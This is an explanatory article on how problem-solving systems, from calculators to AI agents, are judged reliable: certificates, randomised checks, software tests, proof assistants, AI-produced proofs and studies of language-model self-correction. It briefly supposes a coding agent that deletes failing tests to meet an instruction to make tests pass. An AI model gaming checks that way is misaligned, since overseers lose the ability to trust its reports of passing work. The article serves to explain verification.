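# Reliability and self-verification in AI problem-solving systems: what it takes to judge them dependable

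## What do correct, reliable and verified mean for a problem-solving system?

A problem-solving system is a machine that takes a problem and returns an answer, a proof, a program or a completed task. Examples include pocket calculators, route planners and the artificial intelligence (AI) programs that now prove theorems, write software and answer customers on behalf of companies. Whether people can rely on a system's results depends on how often it succeeds and on its reliability, which is how steadily and predictably it performs. It also depends on who or what checks an output before anyone acts on it. The check is called self-verification if the system that produced the output does it, and external verification if someone or something else does.

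*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic. Their most common concern about AI was unreliability, meaning invented facts, inaccuracies and the work of checking for them.

### From calculators to agents

A calculator follows a fixed procedure, so pressing the same keys always produces the same result, and nobody disputes what the right result is. A route planner also follows a fixed procedure, but its map may be out of date, and the "best" route may mean the shortest, the quickest or the cheapest.

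A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training on a very large body of text sets the model's internal numbers, which it uses to assign a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as software that searches the web, runs code, edits files or issues refunds. The surrounding program carries out each tool call the model writes, returns the result to the model as more text, and continues until the task ends. An agent's output can therefore be a changed database or a cancelled booking as well as a paragraph.

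A language model may give different answers to the same question. This variation is partly deliberate. Most services choose each token by a weighted random draw, so two runs can diverge at any token, and that difference affects all the text that follows. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable.

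In practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 engineering study from Thinking Machines Lab, traces the remaining variation to how busy the server is. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round as they calculate, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the arithmetic routines add numbers. This shifts the probabilities very slightly. If two tokens were nearly tied, the shift can change which one is more probable, and the texts differ from that point on.

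*Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Lu, 2025) reports a measurement by Thinking Machines Lab on Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. A thousand runs at temperature zero gave 80 distinct outputs, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. Distinct outputs may give the same answer in different words, so there were at most 80 different answers. The lab also explains how to write arithmetic routines that give the same result at any batch size, which makes variation from batch size an engineering choice. An agent's results may also vary because the websites and databases it consults can change between runs.

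### Faults, errors and failures

In 1980, computer engineers began to settle on common terms for what goes wrong in a system, when two professional bodies formed a joint committee on terminology. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out the full scheme. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error.

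Suppose a route planner's map shows a closed bridge as open. This is a fault, and it lies dormant until someone asks for a route across the river. That request activates the fault, and the planner's working memory now holds an impassable route, which is an error. If the planner displays that route, it has failed. If it instead finds a quicker route over another bridge, it discards the bad one and the driver never learns of it. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors, like this one, never reach the outside of the system.

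The scheme also fits a language model, though less neatly. A mistake partway through a long calculation is an error, and it becomes a failure if it makes the final answer wrong. The fault behind it is hard to locate because the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and there may be no single line of code to correct. In everyday speech and most writing on machine learning, "error" means a wrong answer, which is a failure in the engineers' scheme.

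Failures differ in whether the system signals them and in how much harm they do. A route planner that displays "no route found" has signalled its failure, and the driver loses a few minutes. If the planner directs the driver to a closed bridge without warning, the failure is unsignalled. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor when the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude larger.

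### Verification and validation

Calling an output correct requires a specification, a precise statement of what counts as correct. Verification is checking whether the output meets the specification, and validation is checking whether the specification was the right one. Lecture slides from UC Irvine, which draw on a 1984 paper by the software engineer Barry Boehm, phrase verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

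A program can pass verification and still be useless. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that takes a list of numbers and returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The programmer forgot to write that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, and checking the program against the original wording would not reveal the omission.

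NASA's *Product Validation*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification supplies evidence that the product meets every "shall" statement in the requirements. Validation tests the product in its intended setting, with its intended users where possible. Some systems pass verification but fail validation, which leads to rework and sometimes to cancellation. To prevent this, NASA recommends writing down early how people will operate the product and continuing to consult those users as the design develops.

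Avižienis and colleagues define failure relative to what the system is for, so a service can comply with its written specification and still fail its users. Sometimes people recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and they may disagree about whether it was a failure. Such failures are common with language models because the specification is often a sentence or two of ordinary English. If someone tells a coding agent to make all the tests pass and it deletes the tests that fail, the agent has arguably followed the instruction as written.

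### Accuracy and reliability

People often confuse the correctness of an answer with the accuracy and reliability of the system that produced it. Checking an answer settles whether it is correct, whatever the system's past record. Accuracy is the share of problems the system solves, and measuring it takes many problems with known answers. A user can't tell from an accuracy of 99 per cent whether a particular answer is correct. Reliability concerns whether users can foresee the system's failures, and assessing it requires studying where failures occur and whether they recur in the same places. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the Princeton research, that accuracy concerns the rate of failures and reliability their nature.

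An example based on one in the Princeton paper shows why the difference matters. An airline tests two systems, Steady and Shifting, on the same 100 refund requests. Both are 60 per cent accurate, but Steady gets the same 40 requests wrong on every run, while Shifting gets a different 40 wrong each time, with no pattern.

The airline's staff find that all 40 of Steady's failures involve partly used tickets, so they write a rule that sends those requests to a person and everything else to Steady. Steady now decides 60 requests without a mistake, and the staff decide 40. No such rule exists for Shifting. It will get about 24 of any 60 requests wrong on average (40 per cent), and nobody can say in advance which. To be safe, the staff would have to decide all 100 again. Shifting may also be unfair, because it can give opposite decisions to two customers in identical circumstances.

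Steady's advantage depends on conditions that do not always hold. The 40 failures must share a feature that staff can see before the system answers. Otherwise, the list helps only when those exact requests come back. The rule also holds only while the system and the kinds of request stay roughly as they were during the trial.

If Shifting's runs are independent, then over five runs it will decide about 99 of the 100 requests correctly at least once, but only about 8 correctly all five times. Steady gets the same 60 right every time. Anyone who could pick out the right answers among Shifting's attempts would therefore get more correct decisions from it than from Steady. Avižienis and colleagues draw a similar distinction between solid faults, whose effects engineers can reproduce at will, and elusive faults, whose effects they cannot. Rerunning the computation is an adequate remedy for elusive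 faults in software. With a solid fault, rerunning only repeats the failure, so engineers need a second system with a separate design.

Reliability engineers define reliability more strictly than "steady and predictable", as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Calculating this probability requires an agreed notion of failure, a known mix of incoming tasks and fixed operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues, who also discuss this definition, argue that AI agents do not yet meet any of these requirements. An agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, its users may ask for almost anything, and the software around it keeps changing. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure agents' behaviour directly, under the headings of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

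A reliable system can still be a bad one, since a system that failed on every problem would be perfectly consistent and its users would know what to expect. Measuring reliability is therefore useful in addition to measuring accuracy, but does not replace it.

### Checkers and their mistakes

Picking out the correct answers among Shifting's attempts requires a checker, which is any program, model or person that examines an output and accepts or rejects it. Since the output is either correct or wrong, and the checker either accepts or rejects it, there are four possible outcomes.

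| | The checker accepts | The checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is correct** | Correct acceptance | False rejection: good work goes to waste |
| **The output is wrong** | False acceptance: a wrong result passes as a right one | Correct rejection |

Avižienis and colleagues describe the same two mistakes in the warning systems of ordinary computers. A false rejection corresponds to what they call a false alarm, and a false acceptance to an unsignalled failure. The two are rarely equally harmful. A false rejection usually means a delay or another attempt, but after a false acceptance somebody acts on a wrong result, believing it has been checked.

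A sound checker never accepts a wrong output, given a correct statement of what the user asked for. A program that compares a completed sudoku grid with the rules and the printed clues is sound, because it checks everything a correct solution requires. A program that tests software on ten sample inputs is not sound, because the software may fail on an eleventh. Soundness alone does not make a checker useful, because a checker that rejected every output, including the correct ones, would be sound.

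Validation is also needed, to check that the problem has been stated correctly. If the sudoku checker's specification left out the printed clues, the program could meet that specification exactly and still accept any valid grid, including the solution to a different puzzle.

### Reviewed and unattended use

How good a system has to be depends on the safeguards between its output and the consequences. Avižienis and colleagues call a system dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. What is acceptable varies with the use, so the same system may be dependable for one job but not another. In practice, a system is dependable when it is reliable enough, on the available evidence, for a stated use.

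The most important difference between uses is whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect. A programmer who reads an AI tool's suggestion and deletes it has lost a few seconds. Rabanser and colleagues think such review explains how coding assistants spread so widely despite their imperfect reliability. In unattended use, such as a customer-service chatbot or an overnight process that edits a database, the output takes effect without review. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may, in their view, be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

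Rabanser and colleagues recount a case in which the chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed a customer about reduced fares for travel to a family funeral. It told him that he could claim the discount after the journey, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy ruled out refunds after travel. He bought a full-price ticket and the airline refused the refund. A tribunal in British Columbia held the company responsible for what its chatbot had told him. An employee who knew the policy could have caught the mistake, but nobody checked the reply before the customer received it.

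Perfect accuracy would make the pattern of failures irrelevant, since there would be no failures to foresee. Rabanser and colleagues put the accuracy needed for unattended, high-stakes work at somewhere between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent, and doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. They present this as a judgement that could be wrong. At 1,000 requests a day, 99 per cent accuracy means ten failures a day, 99.9 per cent means one, and 99.999 per cent means one every hundred days.

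Human review reduces how dependable a system needs to be only to the extent that the reviewer catches its mistakes. Like any other checker, a reviewer can accept wrong outputs, and one without the time or knowledge to recognise them will accept many. The system then has to be nearly as dependable as it would without review.

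## How can an answer be checked without trusting the system that produced it?

For some problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, so a reviewer needs little time or expertise. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm 83 × 97 with a single multiplication. That check is equally reliable whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a language model or a guess.

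### Certificates

Some answers are hard to check without extra evidence. Suppose a program reports that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, meaning the largest number that divides both. Two divisions confirm that 21 divides them, but a larger number might too. The program can rule this out by also returning the numbers −3 and 7, because −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides that sum, which is 21, so it cannot be larger than 21. The pair −3 and 7 is a certificate, extra output that lets a simple program confirm that the answer is correct.

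In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such checks. They proposed checking each answer as the program delivers it. Programmers could already test a program on sample inputs, which might miss an input on which the program fails, or prove the whole program correct, which was laborious.

Blum and Kannan's checker is a program that may make random choices and may run the program being checked again on other inputs. If that program is correct on every input, the checker must accept its answer. If the answer to the current input is wrong, the checker must report a fault. The checker may fail to meet either requirement, but the user can make the chance of this as small as desired. When the current answer is right but the program errs on other inputs, the checker may accept the answer or report a fault.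 Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to take much less time than the program, not counting the extra runs, which means it cannot simply solve the problem again by the same method and repeat the same mistake.

One of their examples concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same apart from the labels on their points. Suppose a program reports that graphs G and H are not isomorphic. The checker tosses a coin to choose one of the two, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to G. A correct program answers yes whenever the coin chose G and no whenever it chose H. But if the original report was wrong, shuffled copies of G and H are indistinguishable, so each answer has only a 50% chance of matching the coin. A wrong report has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20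 rounds.

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher became interested in certificates because of a mistake in their own software. Their library of algorithms, LEDA, included a test for whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without any lines crossing, a property that matters to circuit designers. Fast planarity tests are intricate, and the one in the released library contained an error. The developers received a graph that their program had classed as non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. Without the drawing, a user would have had no reason to doubt the program's answer.

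Mehlhorn and Näher corrected the fault and changed what the program returns. When it finds that a graph is planar, it now supplies a drawing as a list of the order in which lines leave each point. A short program uses the list to trace and count the drawing's regions. For a graph in one piece, the drawing has no crossings exactly when the number of points, minus the number of lines, plus the number of regions (including the outside) equals 2. A square with one diagonal has 4 points, 5 lines and 3 regions, and 4 − 5 + 3 = 2.

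For a non-planar graph, the program outputs a forbidden subgraph as a certificate. The mathematician Kazimierz Kuratowski proved in 1930 that every non-planar graph contains one of two patterns, possibly with extra points along the lines. One is five points with a line between every pair. The other is two groups of three points, with a line from each point in one group to each point in the other. The checker confirms that the lines the program listed exist in the graph and form one of these patterns. To trust the answer, a user only needs to know that neither pattern can be drawn on a flat surface without lines crossing, which is easy to prove. The user does not have to rely on the hard half of Kuratowski's theorem, which guarantees that a certificate always exists.

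McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011) set out the general scheme in *Certifying Algorithms*, where they call the certificate a witness. Given an input x, an answer y and a witness w, there must be a test W(x, y, w) such that:

- if the test passes, y is a correct answer for x;
- deciding whether the test passes is easy;
- the proof that a pass guarantees a correct answer is simple enough for users to follow.

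In the common divisor example, x is the pair 1,071 and 462, y is 21, and w is the pair −3 and 7. The test consists of two divisions and one sum.

If a fault in a certifying program leads to a wrong answer, no witness will pass the test, so the user finds out at once. The checker may have faults too, but it is short, and Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2014) have formally proved several of LEDA's checkers correct in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*. A certificate covers only one answer, so even a system as erratic as Shifting, from the airline example, could be useful if each of its answers came with a certificate.

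Some claims have no known short certificate. A route through 50 cities that is under 3,000 kilometres long proves that such a route exists. Proving that no such route exists means ruling out every possible order of the cities, and most specialists believe that there is no general shortcut. Certificates that something is impossible can be enormous. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, studied ways of colouring the whole numbers red or blue so that three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, never all share a colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible up to 7,825. The computer-generated proof took up about 200 terabytes, so a program can check it but it is too long for a person to read.

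A system also cannot certify that a summary is fair or that advice is wise, because nobody has written down a test W for either.

### A check that uses random trials

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick check for a very common calculation, the multiplication of two matrices. A matrix is a square or rectangular table of numbers. The usual method for multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications of single numbers. Suppose a system claims that the product of A and B is C. Freivalds' check runs as follows:

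1. Toss a coin for each column of the table to make a random list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two results differ, and otherwise accept it.

Multiplying a table by a list takes much less computation than multiplying two tables. One trial on tables of this size takes about three million multiplications, so 20 trials take about 60 million.

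For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the check misses the error. If r is (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 51), so the check rejects C. Two of the four possible lists for r, (0, 1) and (1, 1), expose the error.

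A wrong product C passes each trial with a probability of at most 1/2. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. Since C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, d, in row i and column j. The trial misses the error only if multiplying D by r gives zero in every row. In row i, the result is d times the j-th entry of r, plus a contribution from the other entries. Whatever that contribution is, changing the j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the total by d, so at most one of the two values can make the total zero. A fair coin picks that value half the time. The probability that 20 independent trials all miss the error is therefore at most 1 in 1,048,576.

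Freivalds' check never rejects a correct product when the arithmetic is exact. (With rounded numbers, the checker has to allow for small differences.) It is not quite sound, because it may accept a wrong product, but the user decides how small that chance is. The bound on that chance holds for every possible error, including deliberate ones, provided that the system fixes its answer before the random vector r is chosen. A dishonest system that knew r in advance could choose a wrong product that passed.

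### Software tests

Most software comes without certificates, so programmers check it by running it. A test gives the program an input and compares its output with what it should have produced. People check code written by language models the same way, both in everyday use and in the benchmarks (standard sets of problems) that researchers use to compare models.

Tests usually cover only a tiny sample of a program's behaviour. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers, the standard size in a modern computer, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10²² years. Freivalds' trials are also a sample, but each has at least an even chance of exposing any error, a guarantee that ordinary tests lack. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, it will pass 1,000 randomly chosen tests about 90 per cent of the time. Experienced testers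 therefore pick inputs where faults are common, such as an empty list or 29 February, but they have to guess where the faults are.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* that a benchmark with too few tests can overstate how often models write correct programs. They took HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems routinely used to score language models, and gave it about 80 times as many tests. The models' measured success fell by up to 28.9 per cent, because the original tests had accepted incorrect programs. The researchers also found 18 defects in the reference solutions, which were supposed to define the correct behaviour.

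Tests can also reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair jobs from real open-source projects. A system edits a project's code to fix a described problem, and a program then runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own repair. OpenAI examined 138 of the jobs, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of these (59.4 per cent) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

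Most of the flawed tests were too narrow or too wide, so they checked the code against requirements that the system never saw. Narrow tests, found in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, require the code to match details of the developers' own repair. For example, a test may call a new function by a name that the description never mentions, so a repair that uses any other name fails. Wide tests, found in 18.8 per cent, check for features that the description does not include.

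The 59.4 per cent applies only to a sample of frequently failed problems, which will contain more than its share of tests that reject correct solutions because such tests make models fail. Even so, 82 problems are 16 per cent of the full 500, enough to distort any comparison between systems that score above 80 per cent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This makes narrow tests especially misleading, since a model that remembers the developers' repair can reproduce the expected name, while a model that works out its own repair fails. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

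The system must also be unable to edit or delete the tests. Otherwise, as in the earlier example of an agent told to make all the tests pass, passing them is no longer external verification.

### What a proof assistant checks

A mathematical proof covers every case at once, which no number of tests can do. But proofs in ordinary prose leave out many steps, and a referee who follows most of an argument may still miss a flaw. Proof assistants, which are programs such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), remove this risk by requiring a formal proof in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step.

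A person or language model usually writes a formal proof in a kind of shorthand. One line may tell Lean to simplify an expression, and another to search its library for a useful fact. Lean expands each line into elementary steps of logic, and the finished proof is in effect a very detailed certificate. A small program in Lean, called the kernel, then checks each step against a fixed set of rules. The search procedures and the language model don't need to be reliable, because the kernel rejects any step that breaks the rules.

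Users therefore have to trust the kernel, which is much smaller than the rest of the software but not infallible. Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues (2020) reported in *Coq Coq Correct!* that people had found an average of one critical bug a year in Coq. Such bugs can in principle make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Users can guard against them by checking the same proof with a second, independently written kernel.

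The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the author meant. Some of Lean's conventions differ from those of ordinary mathematics. Dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 when both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). A translator who forgets these conventions may write a statement that looks familiar but means something else. Another common mistake is to impose conditions that nothing can satisfy. Any claim about all numbers that are both even and odd is true, because none exist. The kernel will accept a proof of such a claim, just as the sorting specification in the previous section accepted an empty list.

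Users also need to know which axioms a proof depends on. An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, but an author can add more, and one false axiom is enough to prove anything. Lean also lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. A single command lists every axiom behind a theorem and shows whether its proof relies on "sorry".

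A set of results that OpenAI published in August 2026 shows what these checks involve in practice. OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its system had generated the arguments, and that its staff had helped to write them up and formalise them and took responsibility for their correctness. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, reports that the proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms. The placeholders in the collection are all in files that let others re-check the proofs with a separate tool called Comparator. One file lists the twelve main theorems by name, so a sceptical mathematician can read twelve formal statements closely instead of 249 pages of argument. The same file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", and human peer review had not yet begun.

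The Lean project uses Comparator for its public leaderboard, where people and AI systems submit proofs of difficult theorems. The kernel cannot review the statement of a problem, so the organisers do this carefully before they add each new one. They then use Comparator to check the submitted proofs.

A formal proof of software also depends on assumptions about the machines and networks the program runs on. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that store data across several computers. The developers of all three had formally proved that the copies of the data would stay consistent. By reading and testing the code, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. They found none in the proved logic, but each proof relied on assumptions about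 its surroundings that turned out to be false. Eleven bugs were in the unproved code that connected the proved logic to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for a solution. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, on 8 September 2026, that an unreleased system had proved that a singularity can form. OpenAI published a written proof and a formal proof in Lean.

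As many as 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem at once and reached a solution in about 88 hours, according to OpenAI's account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, far more than anyone could review. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the argument into Lean and have it checked. Nobody has to read the messages to check the formal proof. A mathematician who distrusts OpenAI can download the Lean files, run the kernel, list the axioms and read the final statement together with the definitions it uses.

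The formal statement needs careful reading. Clay poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI claims to have proved the two that amount to a disproof, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). In Charles Fefferman's official description of the problem, these two versions allow an outside force to act on the fluid, while the two in which the flow always stays smooth do not. In OpenAI's proof, a smooth force drives a fluid that starts at rest. If the proof is right, it answers the prize question as Clay worded it but leaves open whether a fluid can develop a singularity with no force acting on it. The formal statement must also match Fefferman's conditions on how smooth the force is and how quickly it fades with distance. With a looser condition, the kernel would have accepted a proof of an easier theorem.

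Early reports differed in how much weight they gave the Lean check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but noted that further scrutiny lay ahead. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* described the proof as neither independently verified nor accepted by Clay. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the kernel checks the steps, but mathematicians also have to agree on what the theorem means. Clay's rules require publication and a two-year wait before the institute considers an award, and OpenAI has said that it will not claim the prize.

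A formal proof also does not show where its ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related equations, using AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. Buckmaster said that OpenAI began its effort only after hearing about their work. He asked whether the model had trained on their sessions and received no answer. The Pioneer reported OpenAI's reply that its researchers and agents had seen none of the pair's work before its release. OpenAI could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. The source of the ideas matters for assigning credit and for judging what the system can do unaided, but it does not affect whether the theorem is true.

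### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a claimed partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a formalisation in Lean. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one might contain errors.

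OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and that the other two relied on a construction from that paper. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and, in one case, updating a citation.

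Reports disagree about who found the error. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credited outside experts. Retraction Watch did not say who found it. Either way, the error was found only after publication. Formal proof is good at catching this kind of mistake, since the kernel rejects an argument that depends on a wrong sign.

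Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that one error had spread to several papers, and he expected people to find more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the collection, but that figure reflects a single day of corrections, so it is a poor guide to the number of errors. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the part of the collection without Lean verification, which is more than half.

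People have to check these results themselves, and many of the texts are hard to read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant and found only one with a formal verification. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. However, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

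In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said a senior colleague had found one of his favourite problems among those solved in OpenAI's release. He could not make sense of the paper and told her that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Lee also asked one of OpenAI's public models about the release, and it labelled at least one of the prominent results a hallucination. The next section considers whether a language model's opinion of a proof deserves any weight.

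Formalisation would not have helped Lee's colleague much. A Lean proof can establish that a theorem is true without showing a reader why, and mathematicians value proofs largely for the methods they can reuse. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI consulted about the release, said that publication only begins the process of human understanding. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that the group had already said in September that it did not approve of companies testing closed models on hard mathematical problems. The Association for Human Mathematics went further and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

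Others were enthusiastic. Michael Douglas of Harvard University said the release had opened a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had produced the Riemann result would instantly receive a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He was describing how important the result would be if correct, and mathematicians had not yet confirmed it.

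At the end of November, Infobae still put the formalised share at about 42 per cent, though this may repeat the October count. OpenAI had promised further formalisations and money for workshops on the results, but had set no date for releasing the model. The mathematicians the press consulted thought understanding the whole collection could take months or years.

Even a complete set of Lean proofs would not show how reliable the system is. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough. The model's accuracy can't be found by dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems, which gives about 9 per cent, because one family may answer several questions and some correct answers may have seemed too minor to publish. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well. He is sceptical of the company's statement that nearly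 every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he advises treating such claims as unverified until the company releases the model and others can repeat the results. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, although the advisory group had asked for them.

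## Can a language model check its own work?

The OpenAI model that Melissa Lee consulted was acting as a checker when it called a result a hallucination. So were the agents behind the "agent-reviewed" status of OpenAI's August proofs. Unlike Lean's kernel, which applies fixed rules to each step, a language model generates a verdict the same way it generates an argument.

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model might catch mistakes it could not avoid making. But a model that misapplies a theorem while writing a proof may also accept the error when it rereads the proof. To find out which happens, researchers compare models' verdicts with known answers or experts' judgements.

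### Early experiments on self-correction

By 2023, a popular way to improve a model's answer was to ask the model to criticise and revise its first attempt. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this procedure without outside feedback, so the model had to judge for itself whether its first answer was right. They found that models struggled to correct their reasoning and sometimes did worse after trying.

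On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, two rounds of self-review lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 95.5 to 89.0 per cent and GPT-3.5's from 75.9 to 74.7 per cent. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 to 41.8 per cent. Some earlier studies reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.

A review can lower accuracy because it can change right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. If the review fixes 3 of the 10 wrong answers but makes 9 of the 90 right ones wrong, accuracy falls to 84 per cent. If the procedure stops as soon as the model's answer matches the known correct one, it never changes a right answer, so further attempts cannot lower accuracy.

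Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, studied problems for which a short program is a sound checker. They gave GPT-4 three kinds of task:

- combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24;
- colouring the points of a graph so that no line joins two points of the same colour;
- planning a sequence of actions, such as moving blocks one at a time to build a given stack.

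One study compared GPT-4's single attempts with repeated attempts in which either GPT-4 or a sound program criticised its answers. Performance collapsed when GPT-4 criticised its own answers and rose substantially when the program did. Most of the improvement remained when the program gave no detailed criticism and GPT-4 just tried again after each rejection. The improvement came mainly from the program reliably rejecting wrong answers and accepting right ones.

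Stechly and colleagues also questioned the assumption that checking should be easier than solving for a language model. A program can easily check a colouring by comparing the colours at the two ends of every line. But if a language model answers by recalling something similar from its training, it does not carry out that procedure, so the number of steps involved makes little difference.

### Models that propose and programs that decide

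These results supported a division of labour proposed by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). In an LLM-Modulo system, a language model proposes a plan and external checkers accept or reject it. One checker might confirm that each action is possible at its point in the plan, and another that the plan stays within a time limit. If a checker finds a fault, the system adds a description of the fault to the prompt and the model tries again. The loop ends when every checker accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

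In this design, a poor proposal only means that the model has to try again. The model can also help draft the task description that the checkers use, provided that people review it. If the checkers are sound, any plan the system produces is correct according to that description. The system may still fail to produce a plan, because the checkers cannot supply a good idea if the model never proposes one.

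The design suits problems that have a sound checker, such as formal proofs. A person or another language model may be the only available checker for a proof in ordinary prose, or for a judgement about whether a travel plan would be enjoyable. The main question is then how well a language model can check such work.

### Finding the mistake

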